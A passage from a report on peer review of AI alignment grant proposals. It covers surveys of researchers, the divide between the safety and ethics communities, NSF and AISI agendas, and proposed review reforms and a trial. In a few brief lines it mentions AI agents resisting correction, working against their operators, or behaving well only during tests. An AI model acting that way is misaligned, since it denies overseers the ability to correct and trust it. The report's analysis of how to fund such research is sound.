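| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
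| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Training a model to make the smallest average error on its data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on one another | 41% | 44% |

Most academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem, but only three in ten knew that much about instrumental convergence. That idea is one of the main reasons alignment researchers expect a capable AI agent to resist correction, so a reviewer who has never heard of it may not see why a proposal about correction is needed. Among all respondents, 37% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

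Many respondents were also unfamiliar with the more specialized ideas from machine learning. Not knowing a technical term is common in a large field and doesn't show that researchers have neglected alignment in particular.

If a program officer drew four reviewers at random from academics like those in Field's sample, the chance that none knew even a little about instrumental convergence would be about 24%, compared with below 1% for the alignment problem. Program officers don't choose at random, though, and one who recognized the subject could look for a reviewer who knew it.

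Respondents who knew more about AI safety also tended to worry more, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, which would produce some correlation even if learning about AI safety changed nobody's views.

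Field tested this more directly by having some respondents read a short warning about advanced AI or other technologies, while others read a short news article that didn't mention extreme risks. Opinions barely changed, and the small changes could have been due to chance. If a lack of knowledge does make some reviewers skeptical, a few pages of background reading may not change their views.

### How much priority researchers give to safety

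In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% thought that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% thought that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least one respondent in five must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that these risks are generally overstated. A reviewer who holds both views might accept the subject of a frontier-risk proposal as legitimate but rate its importance lower than the applicants expect.

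When asked whether the risks are overstated, academics averaged 3.27 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, compared with 1.57 for safety researchers. However, only seven safety researchers seem to have answered these questions, since all their published averages are multiples of one seventh.

The latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has run four since 2016, is much larger. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS or in one of five other leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The group published the results in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the recent incidents involving AI agents.

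In this survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. According to *2022 ai expert survey results*, 69% said in 2022 that society should prioritize such research "more" or "much more" than it does, up from 49% in 2016. Most of the increase therefore came before 2022, when few public funders had AI safety programs.

These figures are evidence against the claim that machine-learning researchers give safety low priority, but they are less informative about alignment. AI Impacts counts any work aimed at minimizing risks from AI as safety research, so a robustness researcher could have answered "much more" with robustness in mind. Respondents to the latest survey also worried more about some other problems. For example, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, including deepfakes, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

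Even so, many of them took extreme risks seriously. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think a disaster is fairly likely and still be more concerned about something else.

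The low response rates could make researchers look more sympathetic than they are. Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, presented the previous round, which had a 15% response rate. A commenter objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, but acknowledged that the survey team had taken steps to limit this problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. But nine in ten researchers did not reply, so the possible error is large. If only 40% of nonrespondents wanted more safety research, the figure for everyone invited would be about 43%, compared with 72% among respondents.

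#### Surveys from late 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys also find that researchers are worried about AI, though often about problems other than alignment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if developers and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. Alignment research bears most directly on the first. Not all of the experts were machine-learning researchers, and $100 billion in losses is a much lower threshold than human extinction.

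The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% named structural effects such as economic disruption. Fewer chose alignment problems than either of these. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is so small that the 37.9% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen respondents at random. The survey also followed the widely reported resignation of an Anthropic researcher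 who feared human extinction, which may have affected the answers.

A researcher's field may be a poor guide to these beliefs. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors. Other respondents thought the risk was low, and some thought nobody knew enough to estimate it. A program officer who picked a mathematician to review an alignment proposal could therefore get an enthusiast or a skeptic.

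### Safety and ethics as separate communities

Fairness researchers may be further from alignment than other machine-learning researchers are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. From these, they picked out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics with the help of keywords and a language model. Classified by keyword, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed.

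Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community, compared with roughly 50% if the two had mixed at random. The split is probably real, but 51% of these authors had worked on both subjects. The 83.1% figure apparently either excludes them or assigns each of them to one community, because the separate rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) produce exactly that total only if there is no third group.

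The two communities are also less isolated than one might infer from the 83.1% figure. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. If the safety and ethics labels had been assigned at random, such chains would have connected 21.5%.

Fairness and alignment researchers seldom write papers together, so fairness researchers should often be free to review alignment proposals without a co-authorship conflict. This may partly explain why they appear on review panels, if they do. They would also tend to be professionally distant from applicants, and at PLOS ONE, distant reviewers gave less favorable recommendations than an author's close colleagues did.

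Co-authorship can't show whether fairness researchers read alignment papers or would judge them unfairly. Roytburg and Miller chose not to study citations, which would have been a better, though imperfect, sign of what researchers read. Their map also shows little about the distance between alignment and the rest of machine learning, because they treat robustness as part of safety.

They attribute part of the split to a "distraction argument", which holds that attention to unlikely disasters takes money and talent from harms that already affect marginalized people. A fairness reviewer who accepts this argument could understand an alignment proposal and still give it a low score for its benefits to society. Teaching that reviewer more about alignment wouldn't necessarily raise the score, because the disagreement is about priorities.

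### Two agendas for safe AI

In February 2025, researchers funded by the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program met other specialists at a workshop in Philadelphia. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machines. The organizers therefore invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing as well. Nobody on the participant list represented a nonacademic safety organization. The report shows what researchers in established fields consider important in AI safety, though the participants are not necessarily NSF reviewers.

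The table compares the workshop's agenda with the two goals UK AISI set for the Alignment Project.

| | NSF workshop | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harmful actions | Monitor systems and check them against formal requirements | First goal: prevent actions that threaten collective security, even if a system attempts them |
| Building safety into a system | Make safety a main objective of training, alongside accuracy | Second goal: design systems that don't attempt such actions |
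| Systems that work against their operators | Not among the representative problems in the report's summary | Central to both goals |
| Attacks by outsiders | One of four working groups | Not mentioned in either goal |
| Everyday failures in robots and medicine | A main concern | Not mentioned in either goal |
| Success | A system meets a stated requirement, with a formal or statistical guarantee where possible | A system can't carry out dangerous actions, or doesn't attempt them |

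The agendas overlap most on preventing harmful actions. A formal-methods researcher could help keep an AI agent within strict limits without believing the agent will ever try to escape them. The second goal is less familiar, because an agent that behaved well only during tests could pass every check on its behavior and still fail to meet it.

Workshop participants were aware of some of these limits. The report notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, and that tests can miss important situations. It also counts a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons as unsafe, which is close to the concern behind the CoinRun experiment. Participants didn't have one concise definition of safety either, so alignment researchers are not the only ones who struggle to define their goal.

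UK AISI organized its priorities by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that researchers could find the questions closest to their own work. A conceptual proposal therefore had an obvious place in the Alignment Project. The closest topic to conceptual work at the workshop was defining safety, but participants wanted definitions that a computer could analyze.

### Alignment at machine-learning conferences

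Reviewers may be learning about alignment from the conferences they attend. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, papers purely about safety made up 2.8% of the total, or 3.4% if mixed papers are included. Since conferences select papers by peer review, mainstream reviewers must have approved many of these safety papers. The totals don't show how many safety papers the conferences rejected.

They also can't show whether the gap has narrowed recently. The collection leaves out the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning, and these two conferences supplied nearly a quarter of its papers from earlier years. An increase in safety papers could also come from work on robustness or on attacks against language models, with little change in research on systems that pursue the wrong goals. A better measure would apply one definition of alignment to all accepted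 papers in 2023 and 2026.

For empirical alignment work, the gap is probably modest and may be shrinking. Most academics in Field's survey knew at least a little about the alignment problem, and participants in the NSF workshop shared alignment researchers' interest in monitoring AI systems and understanding how they reach their answers.

The critics' concern about unfamiliarity is more convincing for conceptual work. Much of this work appears in preprints and forum posts, which conference counts exclude, and reviewers can't use experimental standards to judge it. The surveys don't show whether reviewers would still give conceptual proposals low priority once they understood them.

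## Ways to change who judges proposals

If mainstream reviewers know too little about alignment, teaching them probably wouldn't achieve much. A short warning about advanced AI barely changed opinions in Field's survey, and Schweiger and colleagues report that training reviewers improves their reviews little or not at all. A funder could instead choose different reviewers or change how much power each person has over the decision.

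### Specialists on the panel

The simplest change is to reserve panel seats for alignment specialists. Program officers would have to make sure that each alignment proposal had at least one reviewer who worked on alignment.

Li's study of NIH gives some reason to expect better decisions, since committees responded more strongly to an applicant's quality when a permanent member knew the applicant's area. But a single seat would represent only one of alignment's rival camps, so a funder would need to rotate it or reserve two. Conflict-of-interest rules would also make the seats hard to fill. According to McKenzie, the National Science Board has recommended that NSF invite reviewers from a broader range of industries and research institutions. This could help fill the seats, since many alignment specialists work outside universities.

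On a mixed panel, specialists would judge whether a proposal is relevant to alignment, and mainstream reviewers would judge whether it is technically sound. For the proposal to define correction, specialists would consider whether a good definition would help anyone control an AI agent, while a mathematician would consider whether the team could prove its theorems. This would keep the independence of outside reviewers without asking them to rate the importance of a field they hardly know.

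If specialists score only a proposal's relevance and other reviewers score only its soundness, the split may not match what each group knows, because specialists' advantage could be larger on soundness. Specialists also have an interest in finding their own field relevant. It may be better for both groups to score both relevance and soundness, so that the program officer can see where they differ.

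The rule for combining the two groups' scores also affects what is funded. If a proposal needs approval from both groups, and each approves 80% of good proposals, only 64% of good proposals will pass, assuming the groups judge independently. If mainstream reviewers approve only half of good conceptual proposals and the other group still approves 80%, 40% will pass. A mixed panel that gives each group a veto could easily be more conservative than the panel it replaced.

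### Letting applicants answer reviews

Some funders show applicants the written reviews before the panel meets and let them reply. EPSRC does this for many grants, and machine-learning conferences do it for papers, so mainstream reviewers in the field are used to it. A reply is most useful when a reviewer has simply misunderstood the proposal. If a robustness reviewer dismissed a study of unintended goals as ordinary distribution shift, the applicant could explain in a paragraph what varying the training data would not fix.

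A reply can do little to persuade a reviewer who understands the proposal but thinks the problem is unimportant. Applicants may also find it hard to raise scores by replying, because in the experiments on how experts listen to one another, reviewers were more willing to lower a score after criticism than to raise it after praise. Those reviewers saw other reviewers' scores, though, and an applicant who corrects a factual error might be more persuasive. Practice at writing replies also helps, which could put a new nonprofit at a disadvantage against a university with a grants office.

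In a December 2025 memorandum, NSF told staff to end local practices that required applicants to respond to reviews before an award. Program officers may still ask for information they need to make a funding decision. An officer who suspected that a reviewer had misread an alignment proposal could therefore ask the applicant about it, but would not be required to.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal even if the panel's average score is too low. In the version Feliciani describes in *Wildcard in the review panel*, each reviewer gets one ticket per call. In the five-reviewer example, either of the two enthusiastic reviewers could have used a ticket to fund the alignment proposal despite their three lukewarm colleagues.

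Denmark's Villum Foundation, a private funder, has used the idea since 2017. Under the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of an international panel independently rate each proposal for originality, impact and appropriateness, without knowing who wrote it. Each reviewer can cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. Staff and advisers look at CVs only afterward, to disqualify applicants who fail a basic check. The reviewers never deliberate, according to Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider's *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (2025).

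Hiding applicants' names until the end of the review could help nonacademic safety organizations, because reviewers couldn't mark them down for an unfamiliar track record. But alignment is a small field, so specialists would probably recognize some of their colleagues' ideas.

Science|Business reported in 2023 that a sizable share of Villum's successful proposals would not have won under a consensus system. This shows that golden tickets change decisions, but not that they improve them. Erwin Gianchandani, head of NSF's directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, told the same outlet that basic research is poorly suited to testing them, because it might take 15 to 20 years to see whether the reviewers who used them were right. He preferred to start with research close to the market. According to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*,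 his directorate is already piloting the idea, but few alignment proposals are likely to go there.

The choice of reviewers still matters with golden tickets, perhaps even more than when scores are averaged, because a ticket helps an alignment proposal only if someone on the panel wants to use one on it. Suppose a mainstream reviewer has a 5% chance of using a ticket on a particular alignment proposal and a specialist has a 40% chance. The chance that at least one reviewer does so is 14% with three mainstream reviewers and 46% with two mainstream reviewers and a specialist.

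The same power makes favoritism easier, because a specialist could use the ticket for a friend or an ally from the same school of thought, and no colleague could stop it.

### Lotteries above a quality threshold

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder picks among those at random. The argument for this is that reviewers are poor at ranking the best proposals. Schweiger and colleagues cite evidence that, on average, the best rejected proposals do as well as the accepted ones on publication and citation measures. If so, a lottery near the cutoff would make little difference to how well funded proposals do on those measures.

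The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Early findings in the academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that the winners were more diverse in ethnicity and institution. Interim results in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) showed that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. The academy's chief executive also said that rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily. Roughly 500 more people a year applied after the change. In autumn 2024, the academy extended the trial to seed funding for early-career researchers.

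These results are encouraging for applicants from less familiar institutions, which might include safety nonprofits. But they cover only who applied and who won, not the quality of the research that followed. Leaving a £10,000 grant to chance is also much easier to defend than leaving one of about £450,000, the Alignment Project's average.

A lottery would not correct bias in which proposals reviewers pass. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 20 of them on alignment, and can pay for ten. If reviewers pass 40, including eight on alignment, a lottery among those 40 will fund two alignment projects on average. If only two of the 40 are on alignment, the average falls to 0.5. A lower threshold for passing would let more alignment proposals through, along with more weak proposals of every kind.

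The critics should therefore prefer a lottery only if mainstream reviewers see alignment proposals as acceptable but unexciting. If reviewers consider the proposals unsound, a golden ticket would help more.

### Program managers who choose

Some agencies let one expert choose the projects and treat reviewers as advisers. At ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, program directors serve renewable three-year terms. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law gives them significant discretion in recommending projects, so they don't have to follow reviewers' scores strictly. They consider what a project could achieve if it succeeded.

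In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used the agency's internal records to compare the projects its directors chose with those that ordinary peer review would have chosen. The directors tended to fund proposals that experts disagreed about more, and they seemed to prefer proposals that reviewers had called "creative".

Averaging penalizes exactly this kind of proposal. A director with such a preference might rank proposals by

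value = mean score + *k* × standard deviation of the scores

where *k* is how much the director likes disagreement. With *k* at 0.5, the alignment proposal in the five-reviewer example would beat the incremental one by 7.3 to 7.0. But reviewers may also disagree because only one of them has noticed a fatal flaw. Goldstein and Kearney's result shows that discretion produces a different set of projects, and the National Academies caution that ARPA-E's unusual features, including its directors' autonomy, don't ensure success.

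The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, applies a similar model to AI safety. Its Safeguarded AI program began with a planned budget of £59 million and a published thesis by its program director, David Dalrymple, who already worked on alignment. He proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of what counts as safe, and a proof that an AI system's actions will stay within that specification. ARIA then invited proposals for particular parts of the plan. ARIA's program directors take advice from reviewers but select projects for what they add to the program as a whole.

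A conceptual proposal can do well under this arrangement, since the person choosing already believes the theory is needed. A mathematician who had never thought about AI risk but could supply a missing part of the plan would probably do well, while an alignment researcher who thought the whole plan unworkable would have much less chance. ARIA's specialist has also built a program around formal methods, one of the fields that critics say is too prominent on public panels.

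The obvious weakness is that the program depends on one person's judgment. If the director is wrong, every project may share the mistake. A successor may also have no interest in continuing the work. It also matters who holds the discretion. The White House plan that NSF has dropped for now would have given it to political appointees. Van Deelen reported that the plan would also have let agencies end active grants at any time to suit their priorities. Neither change would have added any knowledge of alignment to the decision.

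### Delegating to a specialist nonprofit

A public funder could also give a block of money to an AI safety organization and let it make the grants. People who know the field would then choose the reviewers and make the final decisions, and the government agency would not have to recruit such people itself. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that won an AI Safety Fund award, already makes grants this way with private money. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, Open Philanthropy provided $12 million for the program.

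FAR.AI's first choices are not what the critics might expect. The page lists four grants, all to university researchers:

- Nicholas Tomlin of UC Berkeley is studying how to explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform people, for example at chess and Go.
- Wenbo Guo of UC Santa Barbara is building automated tests that include agents that write adversarial prompts.
- Ashwinee Panda of the University of Maryland is trying to make alignment training harder to undo or bypass.
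- Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich is studying robustness against several kinds of failure and attack, including poisoned training data.

All four grants are fairly close to mainstream machine learning, and none is clearly conceptual. NSF's exclusion of research on adversaries would probably have ruled out three of them, so the delegated program widened the range of subjects, but toward security rather than theory. Four grants are too few to show a consistent preference.

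FAR.AI says that, because of "limited evaluation capacity", it considers only researchers whom experts have nominated. It plans to issue public calls later. Nomination saves a small staff from reading hundreds of applications, but it excludes anyone the nominators don't know. A private donor can accept that, but a public funder would have to insist on an open call, conflict-of-interest rules and published reasons. A nonprofit making grants for a public funder would then need many of the staff and procedures that delegation was supposed to avoid. It would also be awarding grants to organizations it competes with for money and employees.

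### NSF's rules in late 2026

NSF has already given its program officers more discretion, largely because it has fewer of them. In February 2026, it had 65% as many staff as a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*).

The cut from three required reviews to two makes it less likely that an alignment proposal will reach a specialist by chance. If one in ten potential reviewers is a specialist and the officer chooses reviewers without regard to specialty, the chance that at least one specialist reviews the proposal falls from 27% to 19%. The officer no longer has to explain in writing why two reviews were enough.

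Much now depends on the program officer's expertise. According to the NSF memorandum, program officers generally have the expertise to recommend an award or a rejection without the usual three reviews. In rare cases, NSF now accepts an internal review, which the officer in charge may write if the subject is within their expertise and they have no conflict of interest. An officer who understands alignment could then supply half of the reviews and also recommend the award, but one who doesn't could reject the proposal on two low scores without discussion. Most panel summaries should now be no longer than five sentences, although they should still mention significant differences of opinion.

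NSF no longer requires external review of proposals for conferences and workshops costing up to $200,000, so a program officer could fund a workshop on conceptual alignment with only the approval of senior officials.

NSF announced further plans in September. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), who was then performing the duties of NSF director, promised to experiment with golden tickets and to offer more short grants for exploratory work, with applications of only a few pages. Short grants would suit the two researchers who want to define correction, if an officer is willing to take the risk. In an earlier NSF program of this kind, officers used only a small part of the money available.

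Stone also wrote that when NSF directs research toward a goal, it will specify the objective and never the method. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems required experiments on an actual system for its larger grants. A future AI safety call that followed Stone's rule might not include that requirement, which could help conceptual alignment work more than any change of reviewers.

NSF also plans to try distributed review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals. The reviewers' expertise then depends on who applies. In a call devoted to alignment, most reviewers would know the subject. In a broad call where one applicant in 20 worked on alignment, a proposal with five randomly chosen reviewers would have about a 23% chance of getting at least one who worked on alignment. Applicants also have a reason to mark down their competitors. Stafford compared distributed review with another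 selection process in *Distributed Peer Review* and concluded that which proposals win depends a lot on luck.

### A trial with three kinds of panel

None of these studies compares how mainstream reviewers and alignment specialists judge the same proposals. A funder could make this comparison by sending every proposal in a small program to a mainstream panel, a specialist panel and a mixed panel, and then funding some of the proposals the panels disagreed on.

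NSF could plausibly host the trial. In September it announced an Office of Metascience (the study of how science works). In October it said the office would test new review and funding mechanisms and share its experiments and findings. NSF designed many of the calls it announced in August to allow structured experiments with review methods, and it has an agreement with the Institute for Progress to run NSF funding experiments. In Britain, UKRI could run the trial with AISI.

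Suppose the program receives 80 short proposals. Panels from the same field often disagree, so the funder would need two mainstream panels and two specialist panels, plus one mixed panel. If the two mainstream panels shared only half of their top choices, an equally large difference between mainstream reviewers and specialists could be due to chance. If each panel gave every proposal three reviews and each reviewer read 16 proposals, the trial would need 75 reviewers. About half would be specialists, and the funder might have to recruit abroad to find that many without conflicts of interest.

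All reviewers would use the same criteria and submit scores before any discussion. Some copies of each proposal, chosen at random, would omit the applicants' names and organizations. If mainstream reviewers gave a nonprofit's proposal higher scores when they couldn't see where it came from, that would be direct evidence for the critics' claim about outsiders.

The funder would average the scores within each pair of panels and list each pair's top 20 proposals. If ten proposals were on both lists, it could fund those ten, plus the ten that only mainstream reviewers chose and the ten that only specialists chose. At $100,000 each, the 30 awards would cost $3 million. If money ran short, the funder should use a lottery to choose among the proposals on only one list, because staff might otherwise pick the ones they already liked.

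One round would be too small to settle much. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates of the two disputed groups, the number of projects needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell a 60% success rate from a 30% one, the trial would need about 40 projects in each group, or four rounds at a total cost of $12 million. That is less than NSF planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. To tell 45% from 30% would take about 160 in each group, which is probably unaffordable. The scores themselves would be informative after a single round, since all 80 proposals would have them.

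The funder should fix the outcomes before the first award. It could reasonably measure these:

| Outcome | When to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on each criterion, before and after discussion | During review | Reveals disagreement but not who is right |
| Whether the team did what it promised | End of the grant | Rewards modest promises |
| Whether others can reproduce the experiments or check the proofs | Within two years of the grant's end | Doesn't measure importance |
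| Whether other researchers or AI developers use the results | Three to five years after the award | May reflect fashion |
| Ratings by new judges who don't know which panel chose the project | Two and five years after the award | Depends on who the judges are |

It should also follow the rejected applicants, as Li did at NIH, to learn what they accomplished without the grant.

Scientists may be reluctant to cooperate with the trial. *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026) reported doubts about the new office soon after NSF announced it. *Scholars ‘not yet convinced by metascience movement’* (Times Higher Education) reported that some researchers fear the Trump administration could use the office to interfere in funding decisions. An independent team should therefore run the trial and publish its design in advance.

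The main difficulty is agreeing on what counts as success. Faherty (2026), in *New Science’s Report on the NSF*, argues that most proposed reforms are impossible to judge adequately because science has no widely accepted, rigorous measure of the quality of its output. The problem is worse in alignment, because specialists who judge the finished projects may prefer the ones that specialists chose, and mainstream judges may likewise favor the choices of mainstream reviewers.

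The funder could ask both groups to rate the projects, and report each group's ratings separately. If both groups preferred the projects that specialists had chosen, the critics would have strong evidence. If both preferred the mainstream choices, the critics would have to explain why. If each group preferred its own side's choices, the trial would have shown a disagreement about what alignment research is for, which further rounds wouldn't resolve.

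Applicants could narrow that disagreement by stating at the start what results would count as success or failure. For the correction proposal, judges from either group could check two years later whether the definition handled the counterexamples listed in the plan. They would still have to decide whether a definition that passed was worth funding, and the AI systems that could show this may not exist by then.
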